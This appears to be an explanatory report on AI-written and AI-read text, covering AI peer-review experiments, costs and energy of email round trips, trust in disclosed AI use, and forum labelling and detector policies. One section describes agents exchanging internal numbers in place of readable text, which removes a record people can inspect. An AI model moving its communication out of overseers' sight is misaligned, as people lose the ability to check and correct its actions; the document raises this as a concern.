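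The experiment compared policies, and many reviewers ignored theirs, so it doesn't show that AI use makes no difference to scores. In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues assigned reviewers to a policy at random and looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The permissive policy changed the average score by somewhere between −0.07 and +0.07 points, with 95% confidence. Estimating the effect of AI use requires dividing this change by the difference in use between the groups. According to the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy used a model, 69 percentage points more than under the conservative one. If the policy affected scores only through this extra use, using a model changes a reviewer's score by no more than about 0.1 points on average. But a detector run on a sample of the reviews found a difference of only 13 percentage points in the share with AI-written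 text. With that figure, an effect of half a point in either direction would still be possible.

Most of the reported AI use was for polishing text and understanding papers, which is unlikely to change a score. An experiment at NeurIPS 2026, described by Baumann and colleagues, compares kinds of help more directly by randomly assigning volunteers to review without AI, with an AI assistant they can use freely, or with a structured one. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing what kind of help each reviewer had.

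### What happens when authors disclose AI use

From 2027, every ICLR paper must include a section on how its authors used AI. If an AI reviewer lowers a paper's score because of this section, honest authors are put at a disadvantage. Leysen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers do this in October and November 2026 by replacing the section in their 150 papers and changing nothing else. The stated AI use in the replacements ranged from none, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that ran the experiments, to an AI that did all the work. The reviewers were Claude and Gemini models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text.

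Help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. The other two statements lowered the average, shown here in points out of 10 for reviewers that gave only a rating:

| AI reviewer | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −4.12 |
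| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Every reviewer significantly marked down papers in which AI had done all the work. For the AI agent, only the reductions by Jev, Sonnet and Argon were significant. Asking for a written review first reduced Flash's largest penalty from 4.12 points to 0.51.

Even a small reduction in score can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which a single AI reviewer chose the best 27.4% of papers. The reviewers aren't fully consistent, so some accepted papers would be rejected on a second reading even if nothing had changed. If one accepted paper disclosed that an AI agent had run its experiments, the reviewers with significant penalties rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than this baseline. A real conference has several reviewers and an area chair, so the effect there would probably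 be smaller.

Leysen and colleagues regard these reductions as bias, since the papers were otherwise identical and the reviewers hadn't checked any code or data. But a reviewer who sees only the paper can't tell whether anyone ran the experiments, as the invented results in Li and colleagues' simulation show, so some extra doubt about a paper produced entirely by AI seems reasonable. The statement that AI did all the work was also the only one describing AI use in which the authors didn't accept responsibility for the content. The experiment can't show how much of the penalty, if any, was for that.

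Authors who expect an AI reviewer to penalise them for using an agent will be tempted to describe the agent's experiments as "assistance". Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring a statement on AI use but consider hiding it from AI reviewers. Someone would then have to use the statement another way, for example by asking for the code and data whenever an agent had run the experiments.

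## What the round trip costs in computing and attention

The AI reviews of conference papers that Leysen and colleagues collected in autumn 2026 cost an average of 5.8 cents each. A model should be able to write or read an email for less, because an email is much shorter than a research paper. An example can show whether the round trip wastes much computing, and whether computing is even the main resource it uses.

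### A 50-word note to twenty people

Suppose an office manager writes a 50-word note telling twenty colleagues that the office moves upstairs on Friday, and that they should pack and label their boxes by noon on Thursday and take their laptops home. A model expands the note into a 1,500-word email. At three quarters of a word per token, the note is about 67 tokens long and the email is 2,000. If each colleague then uses a model to cut the email back to 50 words, those models read 40,000 tokens and write about 1,300 in total.

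Developers pay separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic's product page for a small model sold for jobs such as summarising, lists 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. At the expensive end, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra.

For reading time, assume 200 words a minute.

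| | Send the note | Expand it, and people read it | Expand it, and AI summarises it for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that models read | 0 | 67 | about 40,100 |
| Tokens that models write | 0 | 2,000 | about 3,300 |
| Price with Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 0.1 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Price with Fable 5.2 | 0 | 8 cents | 45 cents |
| Recipients' reading time | 5 minutes | 150 minutes | 5 minutes |

If an hour of a colleague's time is worth $30, the expansion costs the office $72.50 in extra reading when nobody uses a summary, about 900 times the price of writing the email with the more expensive model. With summaries, the computing for the whole round trip on that model costs as much as 54 seconds of one person's time. If even one colleague in twenty reads the full email instead, that person's extra time, about seven minutes, is worth $3.63, eight times the price of all the computing.

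The calculation leaves out hidden reasoning, the text a model may generate before answering. Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the same rate for reasoning as for the answer. If each of the 21 calls to Fable also produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the price would rise from 45 cents to $1.29, which is still less than three minutes' pay.

The paper reviews provide a rough check on these prices. Dividing Leysen and colleagues' totals by the number of reviews gives 1.2 cents a review for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.2 cents for Haiku 5.5 and 29 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures are good only for an order of magnitude, because the reviewers received whole papers and the averages mix ratings alone with full written reviews. They do suggest that human time costs more than computing there too. An area chair who spends five minutes checking a 5.8-cent review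 uses $2.50 of time at the same wage.

Prices also change quickly, and sometimes rise. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, to 20 cents per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By late September, OpenAI was charging at most half as much for that model's successor, GPT-6 Luna. But the price of Google's Gemini 4 Argon doubled on 1 December, when an introductory discount ended.

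The wasteful step is expanding the text. Summarising it is clearly worthwhile for each recipient, because a summary saves seven minutes and costs under two cents, even with Fable.

### Electricity

People who object to the round trip are often concerned about electricity rather than money. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) for a query to a large model, and 3.91 Wh for one about 15 times longer. Microsoft, where they work, gives the median answer lengths as about 300 and 5,000 tokens. Each token written therefore uses roughly a thousandth of a watt-hour, and the office manager's email uses 1.6 to 2 Wh.

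A separate estimate is close to this. *Position* (2026), which treats AI services as a way of turning energy into tokens, lists 1.1 to 3.5 joules per token for models with about 65 billion parameters, depending on their design. At those rates, 2,000 tokens take 0.6 to 1.9 Wh.

The energy used by the twenty summaries is harder to estimate because each involves a lot of reading and little writing. Counting each as a typical query adds 6 Wh. This is probably an overestimate, since *Towards Green AI* (2026), which measured models doing programming tasks, found that writing generally uses more energy than reading. The round trip therefore takes about 8 Wh at most. An average American household uses around 29,000 Wh a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

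Reading on a screen uses electricity too. If a laptop draws 20 watts, twenty people who spend a total of 150 minutes reading the long email use 50 Wh, several times what the models use to write and summarise it. Sending the note instead would avoid nearly all of the electricity used by the laptops and the models.

None of these figures is exact. Google reports 0.24 Wh for its median Gemini text prompt, and Sam Altman has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, warns that the companies' numbers cover different workloads and count different parts of the system. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Even if the estimate for the office email were several times too low, the email would still account for a small part of a household's daily energy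 use.

### The cost of checking

The table's figures are for recipients who trust their summaries. Some won't, and they have good reason to check when a detail matters, such as whether the movers will take an unlabelled box. If two of the twenty open the full email, together they spend 15 minutes reading it, three times as long as all twenty would have spent reading the note.

The manager could save time overall by checking the email once before sending it, which takes seven and a half minutes. The manager, unlike the recipients, also knows what the note said.

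Checking takes longest when the text makes claims that only an expert can assess. Rupert, a web developer who keeps receiving screenshots of other people's chats with Claude, complains that this amounts to "taxing experts to do quality assurance" on a model's answers. He writes that a model asked to choose between two ways of building a website will recommend the one that was popular in its training data. An expert who wants to correct this has to find out what the sender told the model about the teams involved and the software they already use. Rupert would rather have the prompt, which would at least show what the model was told.

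Surveys of office workers suggest that this kind of work is common, though they measure it poorly. The best known, by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. It popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. Those who had reported spending almost two hours on each case, and the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each person affected.

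Two hours is far more than it takes to read a long email. The figure presumably includes time spent asking the sender what they meant and redoing the work, but it may also reflect which cases people remember. Respondents judged for themselves whether AI had produced the work, and the survey didn't compare it with bad work written without AI. BetterUp also sells coaching to employers, so it benefits when they worry about how their staff use AI.

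Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, reported in January 2026 that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is lost to correcting and redoing its output. That figure is also based on people's own estimates, and it covers AI work in general, not just text that somebody else sent. A better study would give teams the same information either as short notes or as expanded emails, and measure how long they took to act on it correctly.

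### Volume and long-running agents

If a million managers a day expanded a note in this way, the models would use about 8 million Wh, as much as 280 American households use in a day. If nobody used summaries, the recipients would spend an extra 2.4 million hours reading. Energy use and reading time both grow in proportion to the number of emails, so volume alone doesn't make computing the larger burden.

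The choice of average matters because a few very long requests use much of the energy, and a median ignores how long they are. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) modelled a mix of requests with a median of 0.297 Wh and a mean of 0.797 Wh, in which one request in a hundred used more than 8.6 Wh. A university that multiplied its million requests by the median would expect to use 297 kilowatt-hours, but the correct total in this model is 797. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day need 0.7 gigawatt-hours, more than twice what their median implies, and 1.7 gigawatt-hours if a tenth of the queries are long.

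Total use is growing. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) cites Google's report that its products processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier. There is no separate count in that total for emails that one model wrote and another shortened.

Agents that work for hours affect energy use more than volume does, because they keep rereading what they have already read. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. It reads these back each time it writes a new token, so each token takes more energy as the text gets longer. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have pushed the median prompt from about 1,000 tokens to 68,000, and calculates that a typical agent request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Keeping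 the stored results for the unchanged part of the prompt saves most of the energy spent on rereading, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much as an ordinary one because the model has to read those results back as it writes. The calculation covers only the graphics chips and is based on measurements of 13 models on one type of chip.

Reusing stored results lowers the price much more than the energy use, so a bill is a poor guide to how much electricity an agent used. For an inbox assistant running on Fable 5.2, reading 68,000 tokens of email afresh would cost 54 cents, while reusing the stored results would cost 1.4 cents.

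In January 2026, Willison passed on a heavy Claude Code user's estimate that a day's use was equivalent to 4,400 typical queries. That came to $15–20 of tokens and about as much electricity as a dishwasher uses in one run. At $30 an hour, this is 30 to 40 minutes' pay, but the computing for bigger jobs can cost more than the people who check them. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate more than a thousand other agents. Suppose a thousand agents each read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000 while preparing a report. If Fable does all the work, with no stored results to reuse, the tokens cost $1,200, or 40 hours' pay. If someone can verify the report in a day, the computing costs far more than the checking. With Haiku as the thousand agents, the same tokens cost $15.

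So the complaint about wasted computing is weak for an ordinary email but can be strong for a large team of agents. Most of what such agents write is not meant for a person to read, which raises the question of why they write prose at all.

### Messages that people can't read

A model has to turn its internal state into words one token at a time, and the receiving model has to turn the words back into an internal state. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways to avoid this, Liu (2026) notes that one token from a typical vocabulary conveys at most 15 to 17 bits. The internal state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers, with a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. That state can reflect which other words the model considered and how sure it was, but most of this is lost when the model picks a single word. Prose also contains politeness and repetition, which help people more than they help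 models.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because capacity differs from useful information and a message has many tokens. A 2,000-token email could in principle carry about 32,000 bits, far more than the manager needs to announce a move, but the email fills the space with padding.

One remedy is to keep using text but stop requiring that people can read it. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents into a mixture of languages, abbreviations, symbols and emojis, which they call BabelTele. They report that the compressed documents kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. When university students answered questions about ten BabelTele texts, their accuracy fell, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed high.

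How well compression works depends on which model compresses the text and which one reads it. On one set of reading questions, DeepSeek kept 96% of its usual accuracy when GPT-5.4 had compressed the text, but only 74% when Kimi had. Heavy compression also tended to make the reading model reason for longer before answering, which offset some of the saving. Compressed to 27.9% of its length, the manager's email would still be about 560 tokens, eight times as long as the note.

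A more radical remedy sends numbers instead of text. The sending model can pass on its internal states or its KV cache, and the receiver continues from there. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatComm*, had one model read a document once and pack it into a fixed set of numbers, which a different model could consult for any number of questions. Let n be the length of the document in tokens, m the length of each question, q the number of questions, and c_E and c_T the cost per token for the model that packs the document and the model that answers. Then

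cost with text = q(n + m)c_T

cost with numbers = n·c_E + q·m·c_T

Sending numbers takes less computing when q is greater than c_E/c_T. It is therefore useful for a document that has many readers or is used to answer many questions, such as an email to twenty people, but helps little with a message that one model reads once.

In Lin and colleagues' main efficiency test, each article came with about 18 questions. The method cut what the receiver had to read 57-fold and let it answer three times as fast. But on three collections of questions it hadn't trained on, the receiver scored 49.8%, compared with 65.1% when it read the full text. A version given the same meaningless numbers for every document scored 43.4%, so the packed documents added only about six points. The receiver was a very small model, and larger ones may do better.

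These methods also need access to both models' internals, and usually either a shared design or special training to connect them. A company can't assume its email assistant will have such a connection to a stranger's assistant, whereas any model can read English. Liu concludes that direct exchange suits closely connected agents whose intermediate messages no user needs to see.

When agents exchange numbers instead of text, people lose a record they can easily read. If an agent orders too many desks for the new floor, the office manager can scroll back through a written exchange and find the message in which "twelve" became "twenty". If the agents exchanged only numbers, the manager would need special tools to find the mistake and could not simply show the supplier what the agent had asked for. Nobody can vouch for a message they cannot read. The agents could write a plain-language copy for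 the record, but someone would have to check that it matched the original exchange, and writing it would use some of the computing saved by exchanging numbers.

### What a cheap filter invites

Cheap reading can also increase the amount of text that people send. Suppose a magazine receives 100 good submissions and 900 bad ones, and its AI reader passes 90% of the good and 10% of the bad. With G good and B bad submissions, the good share of what reaches the editor is

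0.9G / (0.9G + 0.1B)

If a filter passes 90 of 100 good submissions and 90 of 900 bad ones, half of the texts the editor reads are good. If the number of bad submissions rises to 9,000, the same filter, working just as accurately, passes 90 good and 900 bad, so only 9% are good. Running it on all 9,100 submissions with Haiku costs about $2 if each is 1,500 words long. But the editor now needs 124 hours to read the 990 that pass, almost as long as the 125 hours it would have taken to read all 1,000 original submissions without a filter.

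Whether the bad submissions increase depends on the senders. A sender who cares only about the result will submit a text when

p × b > c

where p is the chance of passing the filter, b is what passing is worth to the sender, and c is the cost of writing and sending the text. Say passing is worth $50. A bad text has a 10% chance, so submitting it is worth $5, and a good one is worth $45. When every submission takes an hour to write, at a cost of $30, only the good ones are worth sending. If a model writes the text for 8 cents and the sender spends a minute on it, the cost falls to 58 cents and the bad ones become worthwhile too.

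The filter can be part of the cause. A magazine that had stopped taking work from strangers because it couldn't keep up might reopen once a model does the first reading, which raises a bad text's chance of passing from zero to 10%. Senders can also try again with new versions. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance that at least one passes, for $5.80 in all. One filter would probably treat similar versions alike, but a sender who learns what passes can improve the odds.

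The magazine could use a stricter filter, but to make bad texts not worth sending, it would have to pass fewer than about 1.2% of them, and a filter that strict would probably reject more good ones too. It could instead charge a deposit, which would discourage sending as the LessWrong commenter's karma fee would. A $6 deposit, returned if the text passes, would cost the sender of a good text 60 cents on average and the sender of a bad one $5.40, which at these figures is enough to make the bad text not worth sending. The deposit would work less well if passing were worth much more than $50 to some senders, and it would be hardest on good writers who can't spare the $6.

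## Reader trust and the rules forums have made

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have tried to tell readers when a model wrote a post, rather than charging deposits, so that readers can decide whether to keep reading. How well this works depends on how the information affects their trust.

Suppose a head teacher emails parents a page about a school trip, with a line at the bottom crediting ChatGPT. A father may trust the text enough to believe the date and the price, but still think less of the head teacher for having a machine write it. If he reads only his phone's summary, he also trusts the phone to mention that the children need packed lunches. Researchers have run many experiments on trust in texts and their senders, but they know much less about how far people trust the AI tools that read for them.

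### When a sender admits to using AI

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust, which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 people. Trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it, and familiarity with AI didn't prevent the drop.

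These figures measure reactions to a person or a firm. A student whose professor grades with AI may believe the grade is right and still resent not getting the professor's attention.

Schilke told Ober that trust falls even further when somebody else reveals the AI use, for example by running a detector. That gives senders a calculation to make. Let d be the trust a sender loses by disclosing, e the trust lost through exposure, and q the chance of exposure. A sender who cares only about being trusted will keep quiet when

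q × e < d

If disclosing the use of a language model lowers trust by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 24 (an invented figure), writers lose less trust on average by keeping quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds. A good detector that anyone can run gives writers more reason to disclose, but only for text it can catch.

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), studied why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed written interviews, then ran and repeated an experiment with invented scenarios. In their account, disclosure makes a person's way of working seem less typical. The person then seems less committed to the job and the work less authentically theirs, so trust falls. They give the example of a personnel manager who says she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may feel that she avoided using her own judgment,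 even if the shortlist is good.

If this is right, some of the penalty should disappear as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann think it is unclear whether it will, according to the University of Arizona. The part that depends on commitment could last longer, because readers may see little commitment in a message that took its sender twenty seconds, even once using AI is normal.

### When readers know how a text was made

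Labels also affect what people think of the writing. *The authenticity penalty* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 people evaluated creative writing that they believed came from a person, an AI tool or both working together. Disclosing AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and the effect was negative and significant in 14 of the experiments. The standardised effect, Cohen's d, was 0.24:

d = (average rating without AI disclosure − average rating with it) / standard deviation of the ratings

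If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.24 means that a randomly chosen rating given without the disclosure is higher than one given with it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. The effect is small, but it showed no sign of fading over the period of the experiments.

People may care more about who wrote a short story than about who wrote a technical summary. Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues tested abstracts of machine-learning papers in *LLM or Human?*, with 69 participants who mostly held doctorates or were working towards them. The researchers took 150 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, edit each one and also write a new one from the rest of the paper. About half of the participants knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. Everyone rated the abstracts on a scale from −2 to 2, and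 six of the questions measured trust in the abstract or the research:

| Version of the abstract | Average trust when readers had to guess | Average trust when readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself increases trust, even in abstracts that a model wrote entirely. The evidence for that last point is weak, because it relies on an average of 0.54 differing significantly from zero while an almost identical average of 0.51 doesn't. Disclosure seems to have helped the abstracts that people had written, with or without the model's editing.

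The table may also show the usual penalty for text that readers know a model wrote. Readers who had to guess the origin gave the model's abstracts the highest average for trust, and readers who knew it gave them the lowest. The model's abstracts scored 0.13 points above the human ones in the first group and 0.23 below them in the second. Each average comes from fewer than 40 ratings, so this could be due to chance.

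Knowing the origin also changed what people looked for. Those who had to guess looked for signs of AI. They identified 35 of 98 abstracts correctly, little better than the 33 or so expected from random guessing, and recognised only 3 of the 33 that the model had written. One took clumsy phrasing in a human abstract as a sign of AI. Participants who knew the origin wrote more about missing results and numbers. When they could choose among all three versions of an abstract, they picked the edited one 55% of the time, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference. Leysen and colleagues similarly found that AI reviewers of papers penalised work done entirely by AI but did not penalise disclosed assistance.

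The study didn't ask what readers thought of the authors, which may explain much of the difference from Schilke and Reimann's results. Akpinar and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Rae that asked about both the text and its creator. Readers trusted the quality of a text about equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but they thought a creator who had used it was less qualified and had made less effort.

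### Learning from a model's answer

People who rely on an AI reader may also learn less, even if it makes no mistakes. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants who learned about a topic from a language model's synthesis tended to gain shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary web search, even when the core facts in the results were the same.

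In one experiment, participants did research and then wrote advice, which 1,501 other people rated. The raters didn't know which kind of search each piece of advice came from, but they found advice based on a model's answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and they were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, 2025). People who read through AI can therefore lose others' trust even without disclosing that they used it, because what they write afterwards has less substance.

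The experiments compared a model's summary of a topic with a standard Google search, as Melumad (2025) explains. A guest column in GeekWire describes this as a comparison between AI summaries and original sources, which overstates what the experiments show about email. Melumad and Yun think people learn more from searching because they have to find the sources and put them together. A parent with one letter about a school trip has no sources to find or put together, so a summary of it takes away less of this work. The result applies better to someone who has a model summarise twenty reports before writing a recommendation, though PsyPost points out that people might work harder than these paid participants did if their own success depended on the advice.

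Nobody seems to have measured how often people open the original after reading an AI summary. The closest study, *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, uses eye-tracking to examine how students verify sources when they seek information in three ways. It covers searching for answers, so it doesn't show what people do with a summary when the full text is one click away.

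It is easier to work out when they ought to check. If p is the chance that the summary contains a serious mistake, L is what the mistake would cost and c is the cost of reading the original, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Reading the office manager's original email instead of the summary cost $3.63 of a colleague's time. If one summary in ten contains a serious mistake, and reading the original always reveals it, checking is worthwhile when the mistake would cost more than about $36. Mistakes about most contracts would cost that much, but few mistakes about lunch arrangements would. However, readers rarely know how often their own assistant makes serious mistakes, and they can't learn this from mistakes they never discover. The GeekWire column recommends using a summary only to decide whether to read a document properly. This is sensible if the summary is good enough to show which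 documents matter.

### From minutes of work to marked blocks

LessWrong's moderators first tried to regulate effort. Their 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and left out whatever they hadn't verified. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute for every 50 words. At that rate, a 1,500-word post would take at least half an hour, four times as long as reading it at 200 words a minute, so the writer would again spend more time on it than any one reader.

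Moderators cannot see how long an author worked, but they could enforce another clause, which told authors to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The moderators said that this clause was in practice a ban on AI text, and that they applied it mostly consistently to new users but very inconsistently to established ones.

In March 2026, LessWrong replaced its earlier rule with the one in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now use a block that names the model for any text it wrote, even if a person edited that text afterwards, and for a person's text that it substantially revised. Code needs no block, and neither does text that a model lightly edited or an argument that the author developed with a model's help and then wrote down unaided. One moderator said that substantial revision begins somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences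 and rewriting several in a row.

A detector enforces the rule by rejecting posts that score above a threshold. It now rejects posts by established users as well as newcomers, and the moderators have lowered the threshold.

The appearance of the blocks caused almost as much argument as the rule. The moderator who defended the design wanted the blocks to be unobtrusive so that authors wouldn't avoid using them, and marked them mainly with a different typeface. Many readers couldn't tell where the AI text ended. One was about to complain that the announcement broke its own rule, then realised that its AI text was in a block. Others noticed the typeface and expected to learn to skip text set in it. One commenter wanted to know "who to ignore", and approved of subtle blocks because authors would use them without hesitation.

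Authors will be more willing to label their text if doing so doesn't lose them readers, but readers want the label partly so that they can stop reading.

### Labels that authors don't write

The Effective Altruism Forum began by asking authors to disclose AI text at the top of a post. The moderators rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful. They also decided against leaving everything to votes, having seen many posts that looked worth reading but turned out to contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

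The EA Forum (2026) explained that self-disclosure had failed in two ways. Some authors added notices when they hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research. Others opened low-effort AI posts by claiming to have substantially edited and endorsed them. One reader thought the form's warning box was scaring people into disclosing everything, so readers had to get through a disclaimer about copy-editing before every essay.

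Other communities have had similar trouble:

- Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure as an honour system, because nobody can verify what authors say. Several preferred to describe their AI use only in general terms, since they worried about how readers would react.
- *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some don't disclose because they consider their use appropriate or normal.
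- SymPy, a project that develops mathematical software, asks contributors to name the AI tool they used and the lines it generated. Contributors quite commonly delete that part of the form, according to Benjamin (2026), in *PR descriptions being deleted*. On one day in February, he and another maintainer closed ten proposed changes because the authors had removed the form.

Since July 2026, the EA Forum has run every new post through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Its moderators had already been using Pangram to settle cases and had found it "remarkably accurate". Depending on the score, a post gets no label or is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see a draft's label before publishing it, and can ask the moderators to review a label they dispute.

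| | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who marks AI text | The author, block by block | A detector, for the whole post |
| What happens to unmarked AI text | Software rejects the post if it scores too high | Software adds a label if the score is high enough |
| Who judges quality | Moderators and voters | Moderators and voters |

Both forums use software to decide where a text came from and people to judge its quality. This seems odd at first, because the EA Forum's moderators were worried about posts that waste readers' time. A LessWrong user made the same point about authors' promises to stand by their text, arguing that moderators who don't trust an author still need some way to judge the post's quality.

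One commenter on the EA Forum's policy gave a good reason for the division. They argued that readers can judge an argument for themselves, and votes will eventually sort the good ones from the bad, but readers can't see whose words they are reading, and this commenter visits the forum to talk to people. Somebody objected that the label wouldn't apply to a text whose author put a model's false findings into their own words, but would apply to one whose author checked every claim and went over the wording with a model many times. The objection is correct, but it concerns reliability, whereas the commenter wanted to talk to people. A notice that says which claims nobody has verified, as a LessWrong user proposed, would be more useful to readers who want reliable facts.

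Automatic labels also treat open and secretive authors alike, so readers can no longer give credit to those who would have disclosed honestly. Readers might see the label as routine, or they might react as they do when a third party exposes an author. The difference matters a great deal to authors, and Schilke and Reimann's experiments don't settle which reaction to expect.

### Authors who edit heavily with AI

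Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, often dictates a rough draft. He gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, asks it to keep his voice, and then edits the result. He first understood the new LessWrong rule to mean that four of his popular posts would have had to go in AI blocks. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere, because he sees an AI block as a sign that he should ignore the text. He suggested a tag for the whole post, with several levels of AI involvement.

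A moderator replied that a tag would defeat the purpose of the rule. LessWrong posts often report what the author felt or noticed, and the rule exists so that readers can take such statements as the author's testimony. If a post is "50% AI written", readers can't tell which of the reported feelings the author had. The moderators were much more accommodating about the dictation. They hadn't been thinking of transcription when they wrote the rule, and they considered light tidying and suggestions about structure acceptable. They also offered to look at heavily edited drafts before publication and exempt those whose authors really stood behind them.

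All four of Nanda's posts scored 0.0 on the site's detector, which seems to have reassured the moderators. The written rule depends on how an author produced the text, which only the author knows, but in practice software and moderators respond to how the text reads. A scrupulous author might put a post in a block even though the detector would have passed it, and lose readers as a result.

Other users thought the blocks suited the wrong kind of collaboration, and one argued that good mixed writing almost never divides into human passages and AI passages. Several gave the example of Jan Kulveit, whose posts they valued although he writes them with a model. One user wanted a separate category for such work. Another wanted to reverse the system so that authors marked the sections a person wrote, which would feel more like a choice than a punishment. The moderators agreed that the blocks were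 an imperfect fit. They were considering an option to show the prompt and how much a person had edited the output, but worried that more categories would confuse everybody.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can wrongly flag a human's text as AI-written or miss a model's text. Epoch AI tested for both errors in June 2026, using three commercial detectors and passages of about 500 words. The human passages were written before 2022 by 99 established authors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a request of a few words or by reading five passages by one of these authors and imitating the style.

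| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | AI passages missed, simple request | AI passages missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Pangram could still make errors even though it made none in 495 passages. If its true error rate were 0.6%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in that many passages. On a site like LessWrong, which accepted 507 posts in February, that rate would mean about three false accusations a month. The true rate may well be lower, as Chicago Booth describes a separate test in which Pangram made almost no mistakes on human writing.

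As with the magazine's filter, how reliable a flag is depends on the share of texts that are AI-written as well as on the detector. Suppose a fifth of posts are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.6% of human posts, 97% of its flags are right. At 10%, the rate at which Originality.ai wrongly flagged the human fiction, only 69% would be right, and a fiction magazine that relied on the flags would turn away many human writers.

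Pangram's bigger problem is missing model-written text. It missed only 1% of the imitations in fiction and 4% in blogging, but 25% in scientific writing, including almost half of Gemini's scientific passages. Nanda also shows a model samples of his own writing, for innocent reasons. His posts start from his own dictated words and Epoch's passages didn't, so the test doesn't show that the detector was wrong about him. But it suggests that a low score is weaker evidence when an author works this way. Epoch didn't test text that people had edited by hand, the kind heavy editors argue about.

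The machine-learning conference NeurIPS examined papers that mixed human and AI text when it enforced a rule that authors must substantially write their own position papers, which argue for a view. The detector Pangram divides a document into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags each window for which it estimates a more than 75% chance of AI text (NeurIPS, 2026). The score is the share of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if a person wrote many of its sentences.

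Window size greatly affected the results. With the normal windows, 28% of the papers scored 100%. With windows of about 100 words, only 2% did. Small windows are less likely to flag a whole passage because of a few AI sentences, but they also detect less AI text. On ten papers that ChatGPT had written, the average score fell from 100% to 91%. If a forum turns scores into words like "mostly", its choice of window size therefore affects which word a paper gets.

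The organisers also tried different uses of AI on ten passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, and no passage in which the model had written 20% or less of the text. It flagged the clearly forbidden uses. Ten passages are too few to establish an error rate, but the results support the forums' assumption that light editing usually doesn't lead to a label.

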